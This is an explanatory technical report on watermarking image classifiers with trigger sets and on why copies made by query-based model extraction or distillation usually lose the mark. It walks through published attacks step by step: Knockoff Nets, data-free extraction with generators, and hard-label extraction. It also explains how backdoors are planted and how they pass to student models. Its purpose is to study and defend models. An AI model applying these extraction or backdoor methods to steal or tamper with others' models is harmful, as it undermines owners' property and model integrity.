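# Watermarking neural networks against copies trained from scratch

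## Model watermarks and copying through queries

A model watermark is a secret, testable behaviour that the owner of a neural network trains into it to recognise copies later. Building a good network takes data, labelling, computing time and expertise, most of which a copier avoids. The usual watermark is a list of odd inputs with unexpected answers, known only to the owner. If another network gives the same answers, it probably derives from the owner's. But a copier can send inputs to the owner's network, record its answers and train a new network on them. The new network does much the same work as the original and often lacks the watermark.

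### Classifiers and trigger sets

Most research on the problem concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) represents a classifier as a function F that takes an input x (for a picture, the pixel values) and returns, for each class, the probability that x belongs to it. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

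Training sets F's weights, the adjustable numbers (often millions of them) that determine what F computes. A training program usually starts from random weights and feeds the network labelled examples in small batches. For each batch, it uses a loss function to measure how far the network's probabilities are from the correct labels, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes over the data (epochs), the network can also classify pictures that were not in the training data. Its accuracy is the share of these test pictures that it classifies correctly.

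These networks have more weights than their task requires, enough to memorise arbitrary labels alongside sensible ones. Attackers can use the spare capacity to plant a backdoor, which makes the network give wrong answers only on inputs they choose. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, use a backdoor as the owner's watermark, and researchers still compare new schemes with theirs.

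The owner collects 100 abstract images that belong to none of the model's classes and assigns each a random class, such as "automobile". These labeled images form the trigger set. To mark the model, the owner trains it on ordinary data with two trigger images added to each batch. Adi and colleagues also tried four and eight, with worse results. The owner also publishes a cryptographic commitment to the trigger set, which keeps others from reading the set without the owner's help and keeps the owner from changing it later. To test a suspect network, the owner queries it with the trigger images and counts how often it returns the assigned class. The owner does not need access to the network's weights.

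The marked models learned every trigger and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked model gave the chosen answer on all 100 triggers, compared with 7 for a model without the mark. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the counts were 100 and 1. Test accuracy was 93.8% with the mark and 93.4% without it on CIFAR-10, and 73.7% and 74.0% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, Adi and colleagues again found 100% accuracy on the triggers and a loss of about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary pictures.

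All later work uses two measurements. The retention rate, which many papers call the watermark success rate, is the share of trigger inputs on which a copy gives the owner's chosen answer. The base rate is the same share for independent models, which are built for the same task by people who never used the marked model. With random labels, the base rate should be near one divided by the number of classes, and the 7% and 1% above fit that. The retention rate means little without the base rate. A suspect model that matches 40 triggers out of 100 looks like a copy if independent models match 10, but much less so if they match 35.

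### Three ways to take a model

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its weights. A customer might share the weight file in breach of the licence, or an intruder might take it from a server. The copy is identical to the marked model, so the trigger test works equally well on it.

A thief who suspects a watermark may fine-tune the stolen model, which means training its weights further. Adi and colleagues tested this using as many examples and epochs as the owner had used. They tried updating only the last layer and updating all layers, each with and without first replacing the last layer with random weights. When the owner had included the triggers from the start of training, trigger accuracy stayed roughly the same in all four cases. But when the owner had added the watermark to an already trained network, replacing the last layer with random weights and then updating all layers removed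 much of it, most clearly on CIFAR-100.

Moving the stolen network to a different dataset damaged the watermark more. 72% of the triggers still worked after a move from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, a related photograph collection, but only 24% did after a move from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. These figures somewhat overstate how well the watermark survives, because Adi and colleagues put the original last layer back to read the triggers, and an owner who can only query the suspect network cannot do that.

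Finally, in model extraction, the thief trains a new model on the marked model's answers to queries, without taking the owner's weights. Keeping the weights on a guarded server does not prevent this, because paying customers must still be able to send inputs and receive answers. This report calls the new model a copy, but papers also call it a surrogate, substitute, student or stolen model.

A copy of this sort is a fresh network, meaning that none of its weights come from the marked model. The weights usually start out random, but *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), the best-known demonstration of extraction from image classifiers, started its copies from a public network pretrained on ImageNet. Public weights may help a copy recognise edges, textures and objects, but they contain nothing of the owner's mark, which can reach the copy only through the answers to queries.

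Adi and colleagues did not design their watermarking scheme to stop copying through queries. Their formal definition of a lasting watermark compares the time a thief needs to remove it with the time needed to build an equally accurate model from any other starting point. They exclude thieves who train a new model from scratch, because such thieves can always produce an accurate model without the watermark. Someone who copies a model through queries also trains from scratch, so the exclusion covers them, even though their training labels come from the watermarked model.

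Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, tested the scheme against all three kinds of theft. They mainly studied a family of lightweight classifiers that store one long vector per class, and used small conventional neural networks for comparison. They embedded 50 triggers and tested on two image datasets, a dataset of spoken letters and a dataset of motion-sensor readings. In the conventional networks, and in the vector classifiers that learn by correcting their errors, the mark passed the ownership test on every dataset. In those error-correcting classifiers it also survived fine-tuning on clean data. Extraction removed the mark in every family of model, including the conventional networks, while the copies kept much of the original's ability at the task. The networks were small and the triggers were of the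 plain, unrelated kind, so the experiment does not settle what a better design could do, but it does show that a mark can survive fine-tuning and still be lost in extraction. Asokan, in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, writes that marks embedded by owners during training "cannot resist model extraction". Later designs try to survive extraction, and to do so they have to address the reasons why a fresh network fails to pick up the mark.

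### Extraction step by step

The published attacks differ in detail but share one procedure:

1. The copier assembles a query set, a collection of inputs to send. It needs no labels.
2. The copier sends each input x to the marked model and records the answer F(x).
3. The copier chooses an architecture and starting weights for the fresh network.
4. The copier trains the fresh network on the recorded pairs (x, F(x)) until its answers resemble those of the marked model.

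Some copiers repeat this process, using the first answers to choose further queries. The copy's architecture need not match that of the owner's model. Orekondy and colleagues used one common type of network to copy another with similar success, and found that larger copies tended to do better.

Each query gives the copier more information if the marked model returns soft labels rather than hard ones. A soft label is the full list of class probabilities, say 70% cat, 25% fox and 5% dog. A hard label is only the top class, here cat. With soft labels, the copier can train on the whole list, as Orekondy and colleagues do by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ pₖ log qₖ, where pₖ is the marked model's probability for class k and qₖ is the copy's. The copy then also learns how the marked model distributes probability among the wrong classes.

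Withholding the probabilities makes extraction harder but does not prevent it. On a classifier with 256 object categories, Orekondy and colleagues found that copies made from hard labels reached 76% to 84% of the original's accuracy. Copies reached 91% when the copier could see the two highest probabilities and 96% with the top five. Rounding all probabilities to two decimals made almost no difference. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also lists extraction from hard labels as feasible, and *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that it may take more queries.

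### Where the queries come from

The best queries for a copier would be the owner's training data or similar data. When Orekondy and colleagues queried four classifiers with the images they had been trained on, the copies reached 0.92 to 1.05 times the original accuracy. A copy can be more accurate than the original because soft labels can steady its training. But copiers seldom have such data, as *D-ADD* (2025) notes in describing the usual threat, so they use substitutes.

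Knockoff Nets is the standard procedure for copying a model with substitute data. The copier sends the model random images from a large public collection, whether or not they are relevant to its task, and trains the copy on its answers. Orekondy and colleagues tested this on four classifiers, which sorted general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of diabetic eye disease. They sent each classifier 60,000 images from ImageNet or OpenImages, another public collection, and the copies reached 0.81 to 0.96 times the originals' accuracy. About 1% of the 200 bird species had a counterpart among the ImageNet categories, yet the copy of the bird classifier was 68.0% accurate, compared with 76.5% for the original. Even a nonsensical answer, such as a bird species for a picture of a ladder, carries some information about how the marked model divides up images.

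An adaptive version of the procedure learns which categories of image to send. It favours those on which the marked model is confident, those that bring in a variety of classes, and those on which the copy still disagrees with it. This saved many queries when the image pool included the owner's training data, but only a few otherwise. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the adaptive version in its experiments.

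The accuracy of a copy depends on which substitute data is used for the queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tried to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. The copy reached 93.5% with queries from CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source of photographs, but at most 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. The choice matters less when the task is easy. Random noise was enough to copy a house-number classifier to about 84% accuracy.

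Their own method dispenses with collected images. It uses a generator, a second network that turns random noise into pictures, and trains it against the copy:

- The generator produces a batch of pictures, and the copier obtains answers to them from both the marked model and the unfinished copy.
- The copier adjusts the generator to increase the disagreement between the two sets of answers.
- The copier adjusts the copy to reduce the disagreement, usually several times for each change to the generator.

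The generator therefore keeps moving towards pictures on which the copy is still wrong. To adjust it exactly, the copier would need to know how the marked model's answer changes with each pixel, which queries do not reveal directly. Truong and colleagues estimate this by nudging a picture slightly in a random direction, querying again and measuring the change in disagreement between the two models. One direction per picture was enough, and in that setting about 71% of all queries were used to train the copy and the rest to adjust the generator.

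The copier measures disagreement between the copy and the original by adding up the absolute differences in their logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, over all classes. This raised the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy to 88.1% after 20 million queries, from 76.7% with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure. The house-number copy reached 95.2% after 2 million queries, against 96.2% for the original. The copier can recover close approximations of the original's logits from its probabilities, so this form of the method depends on access to those probabilities (soft labels).

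### What the copier and the owner want

Szyller and colleagues define a copier's success as accuracy close to the original model's, with a small number of queries as a secondary goal. Accuracy is agreement with the truth, while fidelity is agreement with the marked model, so a copy can be accurate without reproducing all of the original's mistakes. The odd answers on trigger inputs are deliberate mistakes that the copier has no use for, so the copier also aims for a low retention rate.

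*T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the copier knows the model contains a mark but not what form it takes. The copier therefore cannot measure how much of the mark the copy retains, and can only take steps that are likely to reduce it. The owner does not know the copier's architecture, query set or training method, and a mark that survives one extraction may not survive another.

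The owner wants copies to show a high retention rate, independent models to show a low base rate so that the test does not implicate innocent people, and the marked model to lose little accuracy. These goals can conflict. An owner could raise retention by picking triggers that any competent network would answer in the chosen way, but this would also raise the base rate. Training harder on the triggers could also raise retention, but might reduce accuracy on the ordinary task. The owner can test a copy only if it accepts queries, so a trigger set is little help against a copier who keeps the model for private use. Szyller and colleagues leave out this case.

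An owner who expects extraction first has to find out why a network trained from scratch on the model's answers loses the watermark, because the remedy depends on the cause. The owner then has to either choose trigger inputs and embed them so that a copy that learns the task also learns the watermark, or mark some of the answers that customers receive. Before release, the owner should extract a copy of the marked model, try to remove the watermark from the copy, and count the triggers that still work. The owner also has to test the triggers on independently trained models to measure how often they match by chance. Without that base rate, the owner cannot show a third party that a suspect model's matches are more than chance. These steps take data and computing time, and the owner has to decide how much of each the model justifies.

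## Why a network trained from random weights loses the mark

A marked model gives almost the same answers for ordinary photographs as an unmarked one would. It behaves oddly only on the trigger inputs, and a copier who does not know the triggers sends none of them. The answers used to train the new network therefore contain little or no information about the mark.

With hard labels, the argument is exact if the marked model classifies all of the copier's queries correctly. The copier then has pictures with their true labels, just as a careful human annotator would have produced. A network trained on them is effectively an independent model, so its retention rate should equal the base rate. But real classifiers make mistakes, and soft labels contain more than the top class, so a trace of the mark can reach the copy.

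### A linear example

Suppose a model computes F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the owner's training has produced the weights (2, 5). All ordinary inputs are multiples of (1, 0), so performance on the task depends only on the first weight. The trigger is (0, 1), for which the marked model outputs 5, the value of the second weight.

The copier sends (1, 0) and receives 2. The copy has weights u = (u₁, u₂), and the copier trains it by gradient descent on the squared error ½(u·x − F(x))². The gradient is (u·x − F(x))x, the error multiplied by the input. For the query (1, 0), this is (u₁ − 2, 0). The second entry is zero whatever u₂ is, so training on ordinary queries never changes the second weight.

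A thief who steals the weights starts training at (2, 5). The error there is already zero, so training changes neither weight and the model still outputs 5 on the trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary inputs with different labels would change only the first weight, which illustrates in simple form why marks tend to survive fine-tuning.

Someone copying the marked model without its weights starts from random ones, say (0.1, −0.3). With a step size of 0.5, each training step halves the first weight's distance from 2, taking it from 0.1 to 1.05, 1.525, 1.7625 and so on. The copy ends at (2, −0.3). It matches the marked model on every ordinary input, but on the trigger it outputs −0.3, just as it did before training.

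If the trigger is tilted to (0.6, 0.8), it partly overlaps with the ordinary inputs. The marked model outputs 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. The fresh copy outputs 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = 0.96, up from −0.18 before training. The first weight supplies 1.2 of the marked model's 5.2, and the copy has learned all of that part. The second weight supplies the other 4, which the copy lacks.

| Model | Final weights | Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (0, 1) | Answer to (0.6, 0.8) |
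|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model | (2, 5) | 2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Copy started from the stolen weights | (2, 5) | 2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Copy started at (0.1, −0.3) | (2, −0.3) | 2 | −0.3 | 0.96 |

In the tilted case, an independent model that learned the same task from its own data would also have a first weight of 2, which would also contribute 1.2 on the trigger. Overlap with the task lets part of the answer pass to a copy, but this gives the owner evidence only if the mark has also changed the shared weight, say from 2 to 2.1, because independent models would not have that change. This change also makes the marked model slightly wrong on ordinary inputs, so making the mark transferable reduces accuracy.

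### How much the starting point matters

In a deep network, most weights affect many inputs. Training on ordinary queries therefore also changes weights that the trigger answers depend on, so the clean separation in the linear example no longer holds. As a result, a copy's starting weights may matter even when the copier has stolen nothing.

Research on language models gives some reason to think that a network trained from random weights would lose the mark. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher, such as a preference for some animal, by training on teacher outputs unrelated to the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises the original explanation by Cloud and colleagues, which is that if student and teacher started from the same weights, then under suitable conditions training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in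 a direction aligned with the teacher. Cloud and colleagues saw no such transfer between models with independent starting weights.

This kind of alignment is a weak guarantee. Suppose the owner in the linear example had also started at (0.1, −0.3). Training would then have moved the owner's weights by (1.9, 5.3) and the copier's by (1.9, 0). These movements are partly aligned, with a cosine of about 0.34, but the copy outputs −0.3 on the trigger (0, 1).

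Researchers also disagree about whether a shared start is necessary for a trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because odd patterns in the data produce the same trait only if the student has the same internal structures as the teacher. The later experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer between pretrained language models that did not share initial weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. Those experiments settle the question for their own setting, but they tested preferences in language models, which are quite different from trigger sets in image classifiers. For watermarks, the
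 unresolved case is a copier who starts from the same public pretrained network as the owner, since results for random weights may understate how much of the mark such a copy keeps.

Starting weights also matter when reading reports that a mark survived. In one setting in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), an ordinary mark still worked on more than 75% of triggers after an attack that trained on the model's soft labels. This result is an exception only if the attacked network started from random weights, because the linear example already explains why a mark survives when training starts from the marked weights.

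### The orthogonality theorem

*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general statement about linear models. The model multiplies an input x by a weight matrix θ to give an output vector θx, with one entry per class. The copier sends queries, receives an output vector for each, and estimates a matrix θ̂ from these pairs. Suppose every output vector the copier receives is orthogonal to every output vector the model gives on some other set of inputs, such as the trigger set (their dot products are zero). Then no θ̂ inferred from the queries can reproduce the model's outputs on that other set, so if it is the trigger set, the copy fails to reproduce the mark.

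The proof is short:

1. The copier's estimate is θ̂ = Y⁺, where Y⁺ stands for the matrix of received answers multiplied by the pseudoinverse of the matrix of queries. (A pseudoinverse does the work of an inverse for matrices that may not have one.)
2. The copy's answer to any input is therefore a weighted sum of the answers that the copier received, c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + …
3. A trigger answer that is orthogonal to each of these vectors is orthogonal to any weighted sum of them, so it cannot equal such a sum unless it is zero.

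The first step assumes that the estimate depends only on the queries, so the theorem does not apply to a copy that starts from stolen weights. The condition also concerns the model's outputs, not its inputs. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the example with weights (2, 5), because that model has a single output and two non-zero numbers are never orthogonal. The same algebra shows, however, that if the trigger input is orthogonal to every query, the pseudoinverse copy outputs zero on it. In the example, this copy has weights (2, 0), and gradient descent also reaches these weights when it starts from (0, 0).

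Even within its assumptions, the theorem rules out only an exact match of the scores, whereas the ownership test depends only on the top class. A copy could therefore miss the trigger scores entirely and still return the chosen answer. For example, with two classes, the score vectors (3, 2) and (2, −3) are orthogonal, since 6 − 6 = 0, yet both give the first class the higher score.

For deep networks, Xiao and colleagues rely on a measured score for entanglement, the degree to which a model uses the same internal features for trigger inputs and ordinary ones. At each layer, they average the network's activity separately over the trigger inputs and the ordinary inputs, then take the absolute cosine between the two averages. The score is the smallest value across all layers, because they reason that one layer without overlap is enough to block the transfer.

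They compared this score with retention in copies for seven kinds of watermark and backdoor. Retention rose with the score and dropped sharply when the score fell below 0.3. The trigger's appearance mattered much less. Even a sticker pasted onto the picture passed to copies well when its score was high. This is a correlation across designs under one extraction attack, but it fits the idea that overlap determines how much of the mark passes to a copy.

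### A shared neuron is not enough

A copy can lose the mark even if the mark uses the same neurons as the task. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) constructed a small network where this happens in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*.

The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1 for ordinary inputs. It should return 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise. The mark is that it should also return 1 whenever x₂ = −1, a value that ordinary inputs never take. The network has three hidden neurons of the common ReLU type, R(z) = max(0, z), which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero:

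F(x) = σ( R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1 )

The function σ turns the sum into a probability, which is above one half when the sum is positive. On ordinary inputs all three neurons are active and the sum simplifies to x₁ + 2x₂ − (x₂ + 2) + 1 = x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the network does the task perfectly. On the trigger, x₂ = −1, so the second neuron gives 0, but the third is still active and gives 1. The sum is then x₁ − 1 + 1 = x₁, which is positive, so the network returns 1 as the owner intended.

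Jia and colleagues then trained a copy on the marked network's answers to ordinary inputs. It came out as

F̂(x) = σ( 0.96R(x₁) + 0.54R(x₂) + 0.54R(x₂) − 1 )

On ordinary inputs, the sum is 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1, which is very close to the correct rule. On the trigger, both x₂ terms are zero and the sum is at most 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, so the copy returns 0 and the mark is lost.

Ordinary answers show only the combined effect of the second and third neurons, which is to add x₂ to the sum. The marked network does this with one neuron that switches off below 0 and another that switches off below −2, while the copy uses two that both switch off below 0. The two pairs give the same output for every query between 0 and 1 but different outputs at −1. So a shared neuron helps the owner only when ordinary answers also determine what that neuron does on the trigger.

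Jia and colleagues found less sharing in trained networks than in this constructed one. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and marked it by putting a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of some images and changing their labels. They recorded how often each neuron was active. Marked images activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them, probably because detecting a square is easier than recognizing a digit. A deeper network showed the same pattern. Jia and colleagues conclude that ordinary training splits a marked model roughly into two sub-models, one for the task and one for the mark.

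They measured the consequence by extracting models that carried such a mark. They assumed a strong copier who knows the owner's architecture and queries the model with the owner's training inputs, but doesn't have the labels. The trigger figures below are success rates minus an unmarked model's rate, so zero means no evidence of a mark.

| Dataset | Accuracy: marked model | Accuracy: copy | Triggers: marked model | Triggers: copy |
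|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03% | 98.79% | 99.98% | 0.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 90.48% | 89.80% | 98.76% | 8.96% |
| Fashion MNIST, deeper network | 91.64% | 91.05% | 75.60% | 5.68% |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 98.11% | 97.30% | 98.67% | 3.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.82% | 81.62% | 19.90% | 7.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.11% | 47.42% | 8.37% | 8.31% |

In the first four rows, the mark worked well in the original and nearly vanished from copies that lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the mark barely worked even in the original, so those rows are weak evidence about extraction. Jia and colleagues' own remedy, which trains the model to use the same features for triggers and ordinary inputs, strengthened the mark in the copy on every dataset.

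### Extraction from hard labels alone

The copier in these tests had the owner's own training inputs. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave their copier less in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*. They hypothesized that a marked model's inputs come from two separate populations, ordinary inputs, which it classifies correctly, and triggers, which it has been trained to misclassify. A copier who samples only ordinary inputs should therefore obtain a model without the mark.

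For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Shafieinejad and colleagues split the training data in half. The owner trained the marked model on one half, and the copier used the other half, without its labels, as queries. For CIFAR-100, they let the two sets overlap because halving the data would have lowered accuracy by about 10%. The copy started from random weights, and the copier saw only hard labels. They gave the copy the same architecture as the marked model as the worst case for the copier, since similar models are more likely to pass on a backdoor.

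They tested three types of trigger:

- Logo: the owner adds a fixed visual marker, such as a piece of text, to training images and assigns all of them to one class.
- Noise: the owner adds one fixed pattern of random noise to training images and again assigns them to one class.
- Abstract images: the owner uses unrelated pictures, as Adi and colleagues did.

For logos and noise, the test uses new images that carry the same pattern, but for abstract images it reuses the ones the owner trained on.

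| Dataset | Trigger type | Accuracy lost by the copy | Retention rate | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logo | 0.3% | 9.6% | 10% |
| MNIST | Noise | 0.2% | 8.5% | 10% |
| MNIST | Abstract images | 0.2% | 8.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logo | 3.7% | 8.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 2.4% | 3.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Abstract images | 3.0% | 20% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Abstract images | 1.2% | 1% | 1% |

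In six of the seven cases, the copy did no better on the triggers than random guessing. In the seventh, which used abstract images on CIFAR-10, retention was twice the chance rate. Shafieinejad and colleagues count a mark as fully removed only if retention exceeds chance by no more than a negligible amount, and this case may not meet that standard. Even so, retention at that level would give an owner only weak evidence, particularly with a small trigger set.

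Shafieinejad and colleagues also copied the marked model at various stages of its training, and copies of unfinished models kept more of the mark. They attribute this to the number of triggers. These logo images made up about a tenth of the training data and all belonged to one class, so that class had roughly twice its normal share of examples. A half-trained model predicts that class too often, even on ordinary pictures, and the copy learns the same bias. As training continues, the marked model stops making these mistakes, so the copy has less bias to learn. They infer that with their attack a mark can pass only through the marked model's errors on ordinary inputs, and that these errors have to be quite large.

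### Distillation into a smaller network

Soft labels can carry more information about a mark than the top class alone, because the remaining probabilities can reveal something even when the top class is correct. *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (Yang, Dang and Chang, 2019) tested this with distillation, a standard way to compress a large network (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student). The student starts from random weights and trains on both the teacher's soft labels and the true labels. Extraction is similar, but an extractor usually has no true labels.

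Yang and colleagues trained the marked model on 80% of the data and distilled it with the remaining 20%. The triggers were 1,000 meaningless images with random labels, each made by moving a dot at random across a blank picture. To correct for lucky guesses they rescaled the share A of triggers answered as chosen, with c the number of classes:

score = max( (A − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c), 0 )

A score of 1 means that every trigger works, and 0 means that triggers work no more often than chance. The marked models scored 1 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. After distillation, the MNIST students scored between 0.032 and 0.037, with accuracy unchanged at about 98%. A score of 0.036 means that about 13% of the triggers work, and students of unmarked teachers scored about 0.02. On CIFAR-10, the students scored between 0 and 0.032, and accuracy fell from 83% to between 80% and 82%. Yang and colleagues tried three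 temperatures, the temperature being a number that flattens the teacher's probabilities so that the small ones count for more in training, and the mark did not transfer at any of them.

The same marks survived every change that started from the original weights. The score stayed at 1.00 on both datasets when 40% of the weights were removed, when the weights were rounded to fewer digits, and when the network was fine-tuned on the held-out data.

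Yang and colleagues attribute the mark's loss in distillation to its independence from the task. Their training curves show that the model learned the real images first and memorised the random ones later, as earlier research on noisy data would predict. The order of learning does not by itself prove that the network stores the two separately, but Jia and colleagues' recordings of active neurons also suggest that it does.

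Soft labels sometimes carry part of a mark. Mei and colleagues extracted models that carried an ordinary mark, using the owner's training images as queries. Copies trained on soft labels kept 1.2% of the mark on CIFAR-10 and 34.7% on CIFAR-100, while copies trained on hard labels kept none on either dataset. One possible reason for the difference between datasets is that a list of a hundred probabilities can carry more traces of the mark than a list of ten. Another is that the CIFAR-100 model was only about 70% accurate, so it made more errors that a copy could learn.

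### Queries that do carry the mark

Jia, Shafieinejad, Yang and their respective colleagues all used queries drawn from the same kind of data as the owner's. A copier who lacks such data and uses synthetic or unrelated images instead often copies the mark along with the task.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, treated a backdoor's survival as a danger, since someone who distils a downloaded model could unknowingly inherit a malicious one. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with ten different backdoors and distilled each classifier in four ways. When they used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, none of the backdoors passed to the student. The other three methods use none of the original training data. Two of them synthesise images, and the third uses patches cut from a single image. With these methods, between three and eight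 of the ten backdoors reached the student and worked more than 90% of the time.

Hong and colleagues give two reasons. The first applies to methods that search for pictures on which teacher and student disagree, as the generator in Truong and colleagues' extraction attack does. Adding the trigger pattern to a picture switches the teacher's answer to the backdoor's class but doesn't change the answer of a student without the backdoor, so it tends to increase their disagreement. A search for disagreement can therefore drift towards the pattern even if nobody knows it exists.

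This argument shows that the drift can happen, but not how often. Hong and colleagues add some direct evidence. They shuffled the channels in the teacher's last layers, which ruins its answers on ordinary images but often preserves its answers on backdoored ones, because a backdoor depends on few channels. This test separated clean from backdoored images almost perfectly, and it classified some of the synthetic images as backdoored.

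Drift cannot explain the patches, because the teacher had no influence on which patches the student saw. Hong and colleagues point to the soft labels, which may contain traces of the backdoor even for pictures without the trigger. They do not explain how the traces get there, but the linear example suggests a way. Suppose the copier also sends (0, 0.1), an input with a small component in the trigger's direction. The marked model outputs 0.5, and the gradient now changes the second weight. The copy therefore picks up the mark, but much more slowly than the task. With the same step size as before, each such query closes 0.5% of the gap between the copy's second weight and 5, so halving the gap takes about 140 queries, whereas a single (1, 0) query halves the gap in the first weight. Pictures from outside the task probably contain many such components that ordinary pictures lack.

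Mei and colleagues found the same contrast for watermarks. CIFAR-10 copies kept 1.2% of the ordinary mark after queries with training images, but 84.8% after synthetic queries. A copy trained from random weights starts without the mark, but it can still acquire the mark, depending on the queries. Owners have most reason to fear a copier with a good supply of unlabelled images from the task itself. Against that copier, the mark has to affect the answers to ordinary queries.

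## Choosing a trigger set: adversarial examples and the alternatives

If a trigger's answer depends on how a model treats ordinary pictures, a copy is more likely to give that answer, but so is an independent model. This trade-off differs between types of trigger.

### Unrelated pictures, stamps and blends

Adi and colleagues' abstract images are the simplest choice. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) lists three other early designs: stamped text, added noise and pictures from outside the task. MEA-Defender, a later design, combines images from two classes, for example by joining a picture of a cat to one of a truck.

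An abstract image belongs to none of the classes, so an independent model matches a randomly assigned class only by chance. If the trigger is a photograph of a dog with text stamped on it, an independent model will usually still classify it as a dog. It matches the owner's class mainly when the photograph already belonged to that class, and the owner can leave such photographs out. An independent model tends to classify a blend of images from two classes as one of those two, so the base rate should stay low if the owner assigns a third class.

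Retention varies much more. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares several designs on CIFAR-10 with copies trained from scratch. Copies kept 95% of a mark made from unrelated pictures, 24% of one made from abstract images and 2% of one made from stamped text. Both unrelated pictures and abstract images lie outside the task, so the gap between them might come from their labels but not from their distance from ordinary pictures. A network has to memorise the random classes of abstract images one by one, but if all the unrelated pictures are of one kind and share one class, it only has to learn a simple rule. The drawback for the owner is that an independent model may also put all pictures of that kind into a single class. If that happens to be the owner's class, nearly every trigger matches at once, so 100 such matches are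 much weaker evidence of copying than 100 independent matches would be.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ComMark*, compared more designs while testing a trigger of their own. Their marked CIFAR-10 models were about 88% accurate. They extracted copies with soft labels, using either data like the owner's or pictures from CIFAR-100:

| Trigger type | Retention, similar data | Copy's accuracy | Retention, CIFAR-100 queries | Copy's accuracy |
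|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 57.0% | 52.1% | 74.0% | 43.3% |
| Stamped text | 15.4% | 68.9% | 21.1% | 53.1% |
| Added noise | 8.4% | 49.5% | 15.5% | 57.7% |
| Blend of two classes | 94.1% | 13.6% | 96.9% | 35.7% |

The accuracy columns make the retention columns hard to interpret. A CIFAR-10 copy with 13.6% accuracy is barely better than guessing, so it would be useless to a thief. A broken network that puts almost everything into one class will also show near-perfect retention if that class is the one the owner assigned to the triggers. To interpret the 94.1%, an owner would need to know the retention of independently trained models with similarly low accuracy.

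Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, obtained much better copies of a model marked with blends. Using the owner's training images as queries, their CIFAR-10 copies reached 89.4% accuracy and kept 87.8% of the mark. But the marked model was only 85.0% accurate, while other marked models in the same experiment reached about 94%. It also misclassified almost 5% of its own training images, which an ordinary network of that kind learns almost perfectly. When Zhu and colleagues removed the misclassified images from the queries and extracted the model again, retention of the mark fell to 30.4%.

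Most of this mark therefore reached the copy through the marked model's mistakes on ordinary pictures, the same route that Shafieinejad and colleagues inferred. Zhu and colleagues took this further with a deliberately crude mark, relabelling unaltered pictures of one class as another and training on them very often. Copies kept nearly all of this mark. On CIFAR-100, overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point even when the model had learned to misclassify the whole class, because that class was only one of a hundred. An owner should therefore check accuracy for each class before crediting a trigger type with good retention.

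### Making an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies although a person would not. The usual way to make one is to start from a picture that the model classifies correctly and alter it slightly. Where training changes the weights to lower the loss, the fast gradient sign method changes the picture to raise it, in one step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

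Here x is the picture, y its correct class, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same small amount ε.

Suppose a model has three inputs and two classes, A and B. It computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and outputs A if the score is positive and B otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) belongs to A, and its score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the model classifies it correctly. The loss rises when the score falls, so the signs of the loss gradient are (−, +, −). Shifting each value by ε = 0.15 in the direction of its sign gives (0.35, 0.35, 0.15). The score is now 0.7 − 1.05 + 0.15 = −0.2, and the model outputs B. With ε = 0.1, the score would be 0.1 and the output would still be A.

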